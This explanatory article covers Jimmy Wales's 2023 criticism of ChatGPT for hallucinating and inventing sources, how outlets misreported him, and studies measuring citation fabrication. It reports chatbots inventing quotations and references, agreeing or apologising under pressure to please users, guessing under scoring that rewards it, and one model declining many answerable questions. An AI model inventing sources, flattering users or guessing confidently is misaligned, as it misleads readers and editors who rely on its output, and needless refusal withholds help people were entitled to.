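# Jimmy Wales on ChatGPT's errors and invented sources in encyclopedia writing

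## What Wales said about ChatGPT in 2023 and the tests he described

Jimmy Wales co-founded Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia, in 2001. In 2023 he told several interviewers that ChatGPT could not yet write encyclopedia articles because it made plausible but false statements and invented sources. Wales is Wikipedia's best-known figure, but he does not set its content rules alone. Volunteers write the articles and settle the rules through debate. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind the site, leaves content to them, as Wales explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jimmy Wales*. Editors also overrule him in public. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reports that they called a later suggestion of his the "antithesis of Wikipedia".

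One of the volunteers' rules is verifiability, which means readers must be able to check an article's claims against a reliable published source. Wales told Fortune (2026) that other editors ask where a new claim comes from and quickly revert the edit if the claim proves false.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large body of text to write by predicting what comes next. In 2023 the free version used GPT-3.5, and from March subscribers could choose the stronger GPT-4. Both were prone to hallucination, which is false output presented as fact. That February, Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, spoke of a "convincing but completely fictitious answer", as Fortune (2023) reported.

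### From the Empire State Building to "it's a mess"

Wales's first long comment of the year on the subject appeared in London's *Evening Standard* on 30 March. *Why Jimmy Wales won't yet trust AI to write Wikipedia* (Hunt, 2023) reports that he described the volunteers as intrigued but also cautious, since "the existing models are not good enough". He said that asking ChatGPT for a Wikipedia entry on the Empire State Building was "still a way away", though "certainly closer than I would have thought two years ago". Slashdot's *Will Wikipedia Be Written by AI?* (2023), which has longer extracts, quotes him on the field's word "hallucinating": "I call it lying." He said the chatbot's tendency to make things up was "just really bad for Wikipedia".

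Maruccia, in *Founder Jimmy Wales believes generative AI could help improve Wikipedia*, quotes Wales's account of testing ChatGPT on that same building. Wales asked whether an airplane had crashed into the Empire State Building. The answer was no, but the text went on to call it a famous New York building and to list a B25 bomber crashing into it as one of the most famous things that had happened there. Wales asked whether a B25 bomber was a type of airplane, and the answer was yes. He pointed out that the first statement had therefore been wrong, and the reply was an agreement and an apology.

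A B-25 did hit the building, in July 1945. The model had learned the correct fact, but its output flatly denied the crash before describing it. This is an awkward error for an encyclopedia because a reader who stops at the first sentence leaves with the falsehood. The apology is harder to interpret because Wales did not say that he had ever challenged a *correct* answer to see whether ChatGPT would apologize for that too. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether his objection made the model fix a contradiction or whether any confident objection would have had the same effect. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a long-form interview podcast, suspected the latter. When he and Wales talked in June, Fridman said that ChatGPT "can get bullied into" things.

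That interview, published on 18 June, contains the most detailed test Wales described all year. The same morning, someone had left a note on his Wikipedia talk page about a front-page item that quoted a comparison of a well-known Black American football player to a Lamborghini. The writer cited a study on how much more often people compare Black athletes to inanimate objects, and asked whether the comparison was demeaning. Wales was unsure that race had anything to do with it and wanted counter-examples. A search engine seemed a poor tool for finding them, since it would help only if somebody had already written about the topic, whereas an LLM might piece together an answer from everything in its training text.

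He told ChatGPT-4 what had happened and asked for cases in which someone had compared a white athlete to a fast car. It wrote a plausible essay on why such analogies are common in sport. When he asked for specific examples, it gave three that could have been true, with correct names of athletes and their contemporaries. He googled every quotation and found that "none of them existed".

Web searches found none of the three quotations, so it is much more likely that ChatGPT invented them, especially since it had learned from digital text, where a genuine quotation would probably have left a trace. The searches don't prove this, because a remark from an old broadcast or a local newspaper may never have reached the web. The request also encouraged invention by assuming that such examples existed, when an honest reply might have been that none came to mind. Wales told Fridman that ChatGPT would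 "make things up just to be amiable", and that he hoped it would become much more accurate within three to five years and occasionally say "I don't know". He joked that ChatGPT ought to carry a banner reading "87% bullshit", like those Wikipedia puts on sections whose neutrality or sourcing editors dispute.

Later in the conversation, he said that ChatGPT "makes up references" and that the volunteers had already adopted some policies. He roughly summarized them as "you the human are responsible for what you put into Wikipedia".

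Another story from the podcast explains why Wales minded plausible errors so much. *Biography Magazine* once reported that he enjoyed playing chess with friends. He has no such hobby, so he asked the magazine for its source, which was Wikipedia. A vandal had added the line, and somebody had since removed it. But the false statement now had a published source, so a conscientious editor could have restored it with a proper citation. An absurd claim would probably not have got that far. Wales himself said that a program that quickly generates "very plausible but not true content" can supply far more material for this loop than a vandal can.

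In September, at the CogX Festival, a technology conference in London, Wales said that ChatGPT and similar models "hallucinate far too much". *AI doesn't herald the end of Wikipedia, says founder* (Davies, 2023) reports that his example was asking ChatGPT whom his wife, Kate Garvey, had married. "I get a different answer everyday," he told the audience, and his favourite was the British politician Peter Mandelson.

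This is a useful test despite its comic tone. Wales knew the truth for certain, so he had nothing to look up. The changing answers also help, because if a question has one correct answer and ChatGPT gives five different names on five days, at least four of them are wrong. An editor could spot this even on a subject she knows nothing about, although she would miss the error if a model repeated one wrong name every day.

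At CogX, Wales also gave a more technical explanation than "lying" or amiability. ChatGPT is a "giant probability model that predicts the next word", he said, and "it really doesn't know where it got the information". Wikipedia people who had begun to use it in small ways had run into this problem when they asked how it knew something, because "it has no idea". This matters for Wikipedia even when a statement is true, because the project depends on verifiability and an editor who cannot trace the statement to a source has nothing to cite.

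Wales repeated this complaint at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 13 November. He called ChatGPT "an amazing thing to play with" but said that in serious use "what initially seems fantastic you realize is pretty bad" (Marioni, 2023, *Elon Musk's X is 'not really a great source of truth'*). He expected it to keep improving but thought it was "still a long way" from being a reliable source. He was not alarmed, though, and recalled early fears that somebody would sell a gun or a baby on eBay. He said users had learned to report such listings.

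Tom's Guide's *Wikipedia founder warns against relying on ChatGPT* reports that Wales said in Lisbon that the chatbot does much better on famous people and historical topics, where Wikipedia needs no help. Plenty of volunteers already write about the Battle of the Bulge, for example. Wikipedia lacks writers for obscure subjects, and he said of the chatbot that "on those, it makes a lot of mistakes". If he was right, a good average accuracy score would have been of little use to Wikipedia, since the average would depend heavily on subjects it already covered. He also repeated the story of his wife's supposed husbands, which fits the pattern because Garvey is much less famous than the building in New York. However, he did not compare error rates for the two kinds of topic. He also credited OpenAI with warning users that answers might be false.

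His harshest words came later that month, in an interview with Euronews Next, the technology section of the broadcaster Euronews. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Founder Says ChatGPT-4 Is Terrible At Writing Wikipedia Articles* (2023) reprints them. Wales said ChatGPT-4 was "terrible" at writing a Wikipedia article and "doesn't work at all". He said it left a lot out, made believable errors, and "makes up sources and it's a mess". Of his 2023 comments, this is the only one that assesses GPT-4 at writing an article, and it is the least detailed.

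### How much the anecdotes can carry

The published quotations don't establish whether Wales himself had GPT-4 write an article. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Wikipedia writing is "terrible" and a "mess"* says that he called "a Wikipedia article written with ChatGPT-4" terrible, without saying who had produced it or what it was about. Geek Room's *AI can turn into a "Superman" within 50 years* (2023), a loose retelling, has the phrase "written today", which sounds more like a judgement on any such article than on a particular one. He may have been summing up attempts by several people, including himself.

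The accounts of the other tests are also incomplete. None gives the exact prompts or the full outputs. Wales named the model for the athlete question but not for the questions about his wife and the Empire State Building. The *Evening Standard* interview ran sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, so he may well have had the bomber conversation with the older model. He probably didn't mean "everyday" as a literal count. He also didn't say whether the chatbot could search the web while it answered, which would affect how to interpret a wrong answer.

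Wales said in June and again in November that ChatGPT makes up sources, a charge that later drew more attention than his others. But he did not ask for a list of references and check it in any of the tests he described. The athlete quotations come closest, because a made-up remark by a real person can be exposed in the same way as a citation to a work that does not exist, by searching for it and finding nothing. His statement about references rests on experience that he did not describe.

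Wales needed only one checked case to show that GPT-4 could invent quotations and attach real names to them, and he had three in one reply. Three cases are too few to estimate precisely how often it did so. Even if the quotations were independent draws, three failures out of three would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 29 to 100 per cent. They were not independent, because one prompt produced all three, and that prompt practically asked for something that might not exist.

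People also retell funny failures more than correct answers, but Wales volunteered successes too. He told Fridman that for his hobby programming he had moved much of his troubleshooting from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to ChatGPT, because it often explained the answer clearly. At CogX he called its jokes "quite clever". He does not seem to have collected only bad examples, so his general impression of the 2023 models has some value as evidence, though it doesn't give an error rate. By June 2026 he thought newer models hallucinated less but still called the problem "very, very bad", according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026).

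### What he wanted AI to do instead

Throughout 2023 Wales suggested jobs for language models on Wikipedia, most of which involved reading rather than writing. In March he proposed giving a model two entries and asking it for statements that contradict each other. A person can find these contradictions only by reading both articles side by side and thinking them through. If the process is automated, he said, "you get out hundreds of examples" for the volunteers to look at.

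He also wanted help finding gaps in coverage. In the spring, this idea extended to writing entries. New Atlas' *Jimmy Wales is considering using GPT to write Wikipedia* describes a scenario in which a model would look for missing pages and then try to write summary entries from information on the web. The obstacle was accuracy rather than money, since Wales reckoned that tripling the number of entries would add no more than £1,000 a year to running costs. By November, according to Tom's Guide, he thought AI was better suited to finding gaps than to filling them. For instance, it could pick out poorly formed articles, or topics that other articles mention but that have no page of their own.

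In Lisbon he added a search for unsourced negative statements about people, which he counted among the "low-hanging fruit". Tom's Guide describes the software as looking for such statements, while Taylor, in *The problem isn't AI; it's us*, an article for the conference organiser, describes it as removing them too. The difference matters because automatic deletion would remove true and important criticism along with the slander, whereas flagging a sentence leaves the decision to an editor, who may know of a good source for it.

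The idea Wales worked out most fully, in the podcast, was to give a model an article and all its sources and ask which statements do not accurately reflect them. He said this would be worth his time if, out of ten suggestions, seven were decent and three rested on a misunderstanding. He could distrust ChatGPT as an author and still welcome it as a checker because an editor can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas a reader may never find out that a sentence in an article is false. According to The Decoder, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already demonstrated a similar open-source model, Side, which looks for doubtful citations on Wikipedia and suggests better ones.

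Some of Wales's smaller ideas did have the model edit text. He told Fridman that GPT-4 was good at spotting biased terms and rewriting a passage more neutrally, though the result could be "a bit anodyne". He suggested that someone with decent but imperfect German might use it to check the grammar of an edit. He also liked the idea, which came to him during the interview, of having a model read the discussion behind an article and propose warning banners for it.

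Wales's main advice to companies that build chatbots was to provide citations with the facts they claim if they wanted to get beyond "plausible-sounding nonsense", according to Axios' *Jimmy Wales* (2023). He did not expect a source for everything. He told Fridman that in a blog post he would not cite anyone for Austin being a city in Texas, but that a writer who has done research and relied heavily on a source should name it.

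On its own, the advice does not resolve his other complaint, because a program that makes up sources can attach a citation to anything. It also requires what the field calls grounding, which means tying the generated text to real documents. Wales had seen a small demonstration of this, which the head of machine learning at Wikipedia built over a weekend using OpenAI's models. A user typed a question, such as why ducks fly south for winter. The program prompted ChatGPT for Wikipedia entries that might contain the answer, fetched those entries, and sent them back with the instruction to answer from them alone. This is a simple form of retrieval, in which a model reads documents before it answers so that it need not rely on training alone.

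Wales called the results "pretty good" and said that the method "prevented the making stuff up". Part of the reason is that an entry that does not exist cannot be fetched, so the invented reference never reaches the user. But an entry can exist and still not support the sentence that relies on it, which Wikipedia editors call failed verification. Wales did not say whether anyone had checked the duck answers for this.

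## How the press reported his remarks

Many outlets that carried Wales's remarks in 2023 had not spoken to him. They rewrote other outlets' interviews, mainly the *Evening Standard*'s from March and Euronews Next's from November. Most copied the quotations accurately, but they disagreed in their headlines about what he had meant.

### From "won't yet trust" to "maybe it should"

The *Evening Standard* ran its interview under two different headlines. In print, the headline on Hunt's article was about why Wales "won't yet trust" AI to write Wikipedia. Online, the paper asked, "Will Wikipedia be written by AI?" Slashdot, a site where readers discuss other outlets' technology stories, kept the question and added "Jimmy Wales is Thinking About It". The technology magazine New Atlas described him as "considering using GPT to write Wikipedia". Tangermann's article for the site Futurism, *Founder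 of Wikipedia Says Maybe It Should Be Written by AI*, presented him as close to recommending that AI write the encyclopedia.

The press reports all go back to a few sentences Wales said about having ChatGPT write an entry on the Empire State Building. He thought this was still some way off but closer than he had expected. He also said, "I don't know how far away we are from that".

New Atlas introduced those words by claiming that he was "definitely considering just having these LLMs write pages". But the quotation is about what ChatGPT could do, and Wales did not mention any plan of his own. His estimate of the cost of tripling the number of entries supports the claim better, since he must have at least thought about the idea to estimate its cost. Still, the *Evening Standard* had judged full AI authorship "off the cards in the near-term", in a line that Slashdot reproduces. In its caption,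 New Atlas described Wales as "weighing up whether to begin" using models as writers. That verb may come from Hunt, who wrote only that Wales "weighs up" how the encyclopedia will evolve.

It is also unclear whether Wales suggested that a model could find missing pages and draft entries for them. New Atlas calls this "one possible scenario", without quoting Wales or clearly attributing the idea to him. In the other reports, the model mainly spots the gaps, although Maruccia, writing for TechSpot, also mentions "new ideas and content".

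More seriously, the New Atlas headline treats the decision as his rather than the volunteers'. Some readers believed it. One commenter on the article promised to cancel a monthly donation "if he does", and the article's writer also wondered about his own donations. A better question came from a Slashdot commenter, who asked how Wales could know that nobody was already using ChatGPT to write edits.

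New Atlas also named the interviewer as Daniel Hambury, although the print byline is Simon Hunt's. A Fixation profile describes Hambury as a London-based freelance photographer, so New Atlas probably mistook a picture credit for a byline. The mistake doesn't affect the quotations, but it suggests a hasty rewrite.

Tangermann was more careful in the article than in his bold headline. He wrote that Wales had "seriously mixed feelings" and was unwilling to dismiss the idea completely. That is a fair summary, but refusing to rule something out is much weaker than saying that maybe it should happen, and Wales does not say in any of the quotations what should happen.

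Maruccia stressed the distant future, writing that chatbots "could one day write entire Wikipedia articles". This claim is based on Wales's remark that the day was closer than he had expected. Maruccia called that future "still far away" just after telling readers that things "could change pretty soon", but Wales had committed to neither timeline. The TechSpot headline, that generative AI could help improve Wikipedia, is sound because Wales did propose using a model to find contradictions between articles.

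The print headline and The Decoder's *Wikipedia isn't yet ready to rely on AI for its text*, which continues with "it's getting closer", fit the interview best. Both include the word "yet", and Wales refused for now without saying when that might change. A minor objection is that he called the models unready, not Wikipedia.

The article under that second headline has a worse error. The Decoder wrote that ChatGPT had first denied any plane crash at the Empire State Building and later corrected itself by naming a B-25 bomber, "which is still wrong". A B-25 did hit the building, in fog, and killed fourteen people. By Wales's account, ChatGPT also mentioned the bomber in the same answer as the denial, before he had objected.

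The outlets also differed over what Wales thought about bias. New Atlas explained that Wikipedia's volunteers are mostly white men and that the site tends to neglect subjects that don't interest them. According to The Decoder, Wales saw a risk that AI would reinforce such biases, whereas New Atlas reported that he was unsure whether it would help or hurt. Tangermann quoted him as saying that "a lot of people in the AI world are focused" on the problem, and concluded that contributors might not rely on chatbots for a while. That doesn't follow, since work on the problem could also let them rely on chatbots sooner. The outlets quoted so little of what Wales said that it is hard to tell whether he was worried or reassured.

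### How "misses out on a lot" became "most of the details wrong"

The aggregator One News Page's *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales says AI is a 'mess' now* carries the November interview's headline, which also includes the claim that AI "can become superhuman in 50 years". Lifeboat Foundation's *ChatGPT is 'terrible,' says Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales* (2023) has the same introductory sentence under a different headline, so Euronews Next probably used both headlines.

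The evidence for what Wales said in the interview comes from the outlets that quoted it. The Decoder and IBTimes UK print the same long quotation, including the slip "it get things wrong", so they probably copied it from a common text. Their agreement is a good sign that they copied accurately, but it does not independently confirm what Wales said aloud.

Wales criticized GPT-4 as a writer of Wikipedia articles, and the IBTimes UK headline reported only that. Lifeboat Foundation's headline called ChatGPT as a whole terrible, and One News Page's called AI in general a mess. In June, Wales had praised ChatGPT's help with his programming, so the two broader headlines attribute to him a view he did not hold.

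Windows Central's *Even Wikipedia's founder thinks ChatGPT is a 'mess'* changed the wording of Wales's remarks as well as their scope. The full headline puts "mess and doesn't work at all" in one quotation, though the words come from two separate remarks. A summary at the top reports that the tool "got most of the details wrong". But in the quotation that IBTimes UK and The Decoder print, Wales said that it "really misses out on a lot" and, separately, that it got things wrong.

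Omitting a fact is a different failure from getting it wrong. Suppose an article should contain a hundred facts. One draft covers only forty and gets four of them wrong, so it is incomplete but 90% accurate. Another covers all hundred but gets sixty wrong. The shorter draft would cause Wikipedia less trouble, because an editor can add what is missing but has to find a plausible falsehood before she can remove it.

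The word "most" is also an invention, because Wales gave no error rate in the quoted words. Later in the article, Windows Central wrote that the tool "sometimes gets things wrong", which is hard to reconcile with "most". It also wrote that ChatGPT misses "fine details", a phrase that makes the complaint about omissions sound milder than it was and would not describe, for example, a biography that left out its subject's entire career.

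The same article put his complaint under the subheading "ChatGPT might be on a downward spiral", next to a July study that it treated as evidence of the chatbot "getting dumber". But in the remarks it quoted, Wales did not compare GPT-4 with an earlier version. Marioni reported that Wales had predicted in Lisbon earlier that month that ChatGPT would keep improving.

Two of the looser retellings look like translations. WBU's *The founder of Wikipedia* (2023), which carries the Geek Room text, quotes Wales as saying the model messes things up "in a believable way", but his phrase was "in a plausible way". Periskopi's *Wikipedia founder complains of artificial intelligence* (2023) changes "doesn't work at all" to "not understood at all". The table compares what the five outlets kept of his complaint about sources, his interest in AI tools for Wikipedia and his forecast of superhuman AI.

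| Outlet | Invented sources | AI tools for Wikipedia | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Quoted | Kept | No forecast |
| IBTimes UK | Quoted | Kept | "at least fifty years" |
| Windows Central | Missing | Kept | "up to 50 years" |
| WBU | Missing | Kept | "within 50 years" |
| Periskopi | Missing | Missing | No forecast |

Three of the five reports leave out Wales's charge that ChatGPT "makes up sources". Readers who did see it may have been puzzled, because journalists often described the chatbot as a kind of search engine, and people expect a search engine to return the wrong document sometimes but not to invent one. IBTimes UK wrote that ChatGPT answers from "the sources it gathers online", and in the spring Maruccia had described "a massive database of text snippets".

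The papers did better at reporting his openness to AI tools. Four of the five mentioned, in some form, his interest in a tool that compares an article with its sources. Periskopi left that out but kept his general view that AI would support intellectual work rather than replace it.

The reports also mentioned a possible partnership with an open-source AI company, one whose software others can freely use and adapt. The Decoder wrote that Wales was "considering partnerships", which sounds further along than the account in IBTimes UK, where he said that nothing specific was in the works. He also told IBTimes UK that he was wary of putting a technology someone else controls "at the heart of your business", because the owner might change direction. This objection is to dependence, so it would apply even to a model that never made anything up.

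### Twenty, thirty or fifty years

Several outlets led with Wales's forecast about AI instead. Axios, reporting from the Web Summit in Lisbon, ran the headline "Humans are 20 years ahead of AI", though the article said the lead was at least 20 or 30 years. Tom's Guide's report from the same conference gave a maximum rather than a minimum, saying AI was "up to 30 years" from competing with humans.

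Outlets also disagreed about the fifty-year estimate from Euronews Next. IBTimes UK reported that Wales expected superhuman AI to take "at least" 50 years, while Windows Central reported "up to" 50. The original headline, "in 50 years", fits either. None of these outlets quotes him directly on the number of years, so it is unclear which he meant. "At least" seems likelier, because Axios also used it when reporting a different interview, and IBTimes UK adds that he placed superhuman AI in the "distant future".

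Tom's Guide quotes Wales's argument for human superiority, that the combined computational power of the brains writing Wikipedia "far outstrips what any company can do now with large language models". The argument concerns 2023, and he gave no estimate in the quote of how fast the gap would close. It also compares the computing power, not the accuracy, of thousands of people and one company's models.

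None of these figures was a forecast about Wikipedia articles. Wales treated AI writing articles and AI matching human thinking as separate questions, and a program could write a decent entry on a village church long before it matched human thinking in general. On Fridman's podcast he had hoped for much better accuracy within three to five years, and in the *Evening Standard* he declined to put a date on AI-written entries. According to the Daily Star's *WIKIPEDAI* (2025), by October 2025 he could not rule out AI writing full pages within five years, though he called the idea "far-fetched" at the moment. The paper's subheading, "Bots could be writing for site within 5 years", is defensible but sounds much more like a prediction than his answer did.

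By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades, so a 20-year human lead is already gone in mathematics, and fifty years looks far too long an estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI. Wales's complaint about articles has not become outdated. In August 2026 he told Fortune that a model would probably be accurate about Taylor Swift, but that "the more obscure the topic, the higher the error rate".

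### A reader of headlines alone

Wales's language about GPT got harsher between the spring and November, but his position hardly changed. In both interviews he objected to invented material and wanted software that would help editors find mistakes. The headlines, however, suggested that he was ready to hand Wikipedia to GPT in the spring and had turned against it by November. The Decoder also noted that he had sounded "a bit more positive" earlier in the year, but added that he was sceptical even then.

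The headlines from Lisbon would also have misled readers. Tom's Guide put "fun but not useful" in quotation marks in its subheading, but Marioni quotes a narrower phrase from the speech, "not good enough for a great many purposes". Marioni's headline was about Elon Musk's social network X, which Wales had called "not really a great source of truth". Wales told the audience that he had promised backstage to take "one whack at Elon" because it always pleases a crowd.

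No headline about either interview mentioned made-up sources. The closest was TechSpot's subheading about chatbots that must stop "lying", which a reader could easily take to mean ordinary factual mistakes.

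## Why chatbots invent sources, and how often they do

A chatbot without retrieval can't look up a source when somebody asks for one. It writes a reference as it writes everything else, by producing one likely piece of text after another. References are all too easy to imitate this way because they follow a regular form of author, year, title and journal, and the training text contains a vast number of them.

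Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a study of how Brexit affected British farming. The chatbot may begin with a surname that often appears near the subject, then add a recent year, a title made of the field's usual words and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but no step checks whether anybody wrote the paper. If a field has 50 well-known authors, 20 plausible years and 10 journals, these combine in 10,000 ways. If those authors have written 1,000 single-author papers, at least 90% of the combinations match no real paper. A chatbot does better than picking at random because it has learned which names and journals go together, but it can still produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist.

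The errors researchers find fit this account. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT attributed only 2% of the articles it invented to nonexistent journals. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the others.

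A model that only predicts words can still reproduce a reference exactly if that reference appeared often enough in its training text. This may be why GPT-4 invented only 8% of the books it cited but 70% of the book chapters, since writers probably mention a book far more often than any one chapter in it. Walters and Wilder instead suggest that ChatGPT may recognize citations and try to copy them exactly, because they would expect all its references to be wrong if it relied on prediction alone.

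### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the point about rare facts precise. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper starts with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, which is easier than writing them. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting, so if it sorts badly, it must also write false statements. Roughly, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting errors.

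Sorting works well for spelling, which has patterns, but fails for birthdays, because a person's name doesn't reveal the date. The paper gives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a naturalist's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, we can use the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many it has never seen, and on those it can only guess. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum error rate from 20% to about 19% when there are 364 wrong dates for each person and a billion training examples.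 It also subtracts an amount that depends on how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which the authors argue is normally small after the first stage of training.

The comparison with birthdays fits only some references. The details of a famous paper appear again and again in other papers' reference lists, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get them wrong. The only local history that covers a village church, however, may appear once or never. The theorem therefore supports Wales's remark about obscure topics but does not explain every invented reference.

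It also qualifies the explanation he gave at CogX. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of text. They deny that predicting one word at a time is the root cause, since people also speak one word at a time. They also think hallucination is avoidable in a finished product, because a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

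Their birthday test closely resembles Wales's question about his wife. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

Journalists put the spouse question to chatbots in 2025 and still got wrong answers. Al-Sibai, who was single, reports in *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To* that Google's Gemini named a Syrian painter, who seems to have died in the 1980s, as her husband. Ben Fritz of the *Wall Street Journal* got three wrong names for his wife, including a tennis influencer's, from models he did not identify. Anthropic's Claude generally declined to answer, and the other two chatbots sometimes declined too.

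When asked about the writer Rax King, ChatGPT repeatedly gave her husband's name as "Levon Honkers", a joke she had put in the middle of her own display name on social media. ChatGPT learns from which words occur together, so the name's frequent appearance beside King's could easily have led to the error. Asking again exposed the error with Wales's question, but it would not have done so here. These cases are hand-picked and come from models that are now old, so they don't show how often chatbots make such errors.

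### Why guessing pays

Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance in the second stage of training, when they refine it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. On most of them, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

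Now suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. The same guess, with a 10% chance of winning 1 point, now averages 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6. Guessing raises the average score only if the chance of being right is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain and loss are both 0.75 points. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), a guess is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The authors want test-makers to use such penalties in the main tests and to state the threshold in each question.

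This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't measure how much less a model would invent under the new scoring. It also matters which questions a model declines. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest invention rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, which leaves at most 37.7% for references to real papers. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and it invented 13.0% but gave a real paper with a working identifier 76.6% of the time. If each real paper earns 1 point, the penalty for an invented reference would have to be about 14 points before Opus 4.8 scored higher. The comparison is rough because not every model received the same passages, but Opus 4.8 seems to have declined many times when it could have given a correct reference.

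### How often models invent references from memory

Walters and Wilder collected their data in the first week of April 2023, just after the *Evening Standard* published its interview with Wales. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on broad subjects, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each. They then searched library databases, publishers' sites and the web for all 636 cited works.

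GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414, or nearly two per paper. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong date or page number. Wales was therefore right that the ChatGPT of 2023 made up sources, though most of GPT-4's sources existed.

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 newer models, released between 2023 and 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were invented references. This matches GPT-3.5's figure by coincidence, since the average includes some very small models, one of which had a rate of 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 invented references in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%.

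The 35.3% rate in 2026 and GPT-4's 18% come from different tasks, so the higher figure does not mean that models have got worse. A model writing an essay can choose works it reproduces well, but in this test it had to fill a particular gap. Also, 50 of the 69 passages had carried an invented reference in print, so some of them may have no suitable real paper to cite. The test does show that recent models still often invent references when they have to produce one from memory.

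Articles that chatbots write entirely from memory have a related weakness. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles without retrieving any sources. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in its own text to new subjects. The researchers then had another model check a random sample of the claims against Wikipedia. The evidence supported 68.4% of them, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided.

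The evidence supported 94% of claims about subjects one link away from Bush and 56% of claims about subjects six links away, but the share it contradicted stayed at 2% or less. Wales had said that obscure subjects lead to more mistakes. This result neither confirms nor refutes him, because Wikipedia covered only about half of the subjects six links away. The claims that were neither supported nor contradicted could be little-known facts or inventions that nobody has had reason to deny.

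### Real sources that do not support the sentence

Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer, but they still invent some references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

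Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for models with simpler search. Most of that gap came from one Google agent, since OpenAI's had a rate of only 3.5%. When researchers gave three 2025 models a tool for testing links, the share of dead addresses fell below 1%.

Tools from the summer of 2026 did better still. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to find papers that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every paper they named exists. Their lists had only 120 entries in total, all on one subject, so the test could have missed an invention rate of one or two per cent. A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, named a paper that doesn't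 exist, but the researchers didn't score that search because the tool had used their answer key.

The errors that remain are harder to see. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had NotebookLM write a review from papers they supplied, it attributed to one of those papers a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarize his paper about poetry workshops. The summary credited the study with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. He writes that invented references have "pretty much stopped" in his own use, but summaries still overstate their sources.

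*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured how often this happens with three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on biomedical research questions. Nearly all the works they cited exist, but of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim. Another 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% did not support it. The last figure depends on the grading model, and was 10.6% with a second one.

The same problem has appeared in Wikipedia's own articles. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings university classes and other newcomers to the site, described it in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* in January 2026. The organization ran 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles.

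Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about a dozen, had them. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education did not check unflagged articles in the same way, so the review does not measure how much worse the chatbot text was than students' own writing. Wiki Education also did not specify in the review which chatbots the participants had used.

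Searching for the title will often expose an invented reference, and Wikipedia's rules now count such references among the grounds for deletion. In cases of failed verification, where the source exists but doesn't support the claim, the same search finds the source and the sentence looks sound. The editor has to get hold of the source, which may be behind a paywall, read enough of it to be sure the claim is missing, and then do the same for the next sentence.

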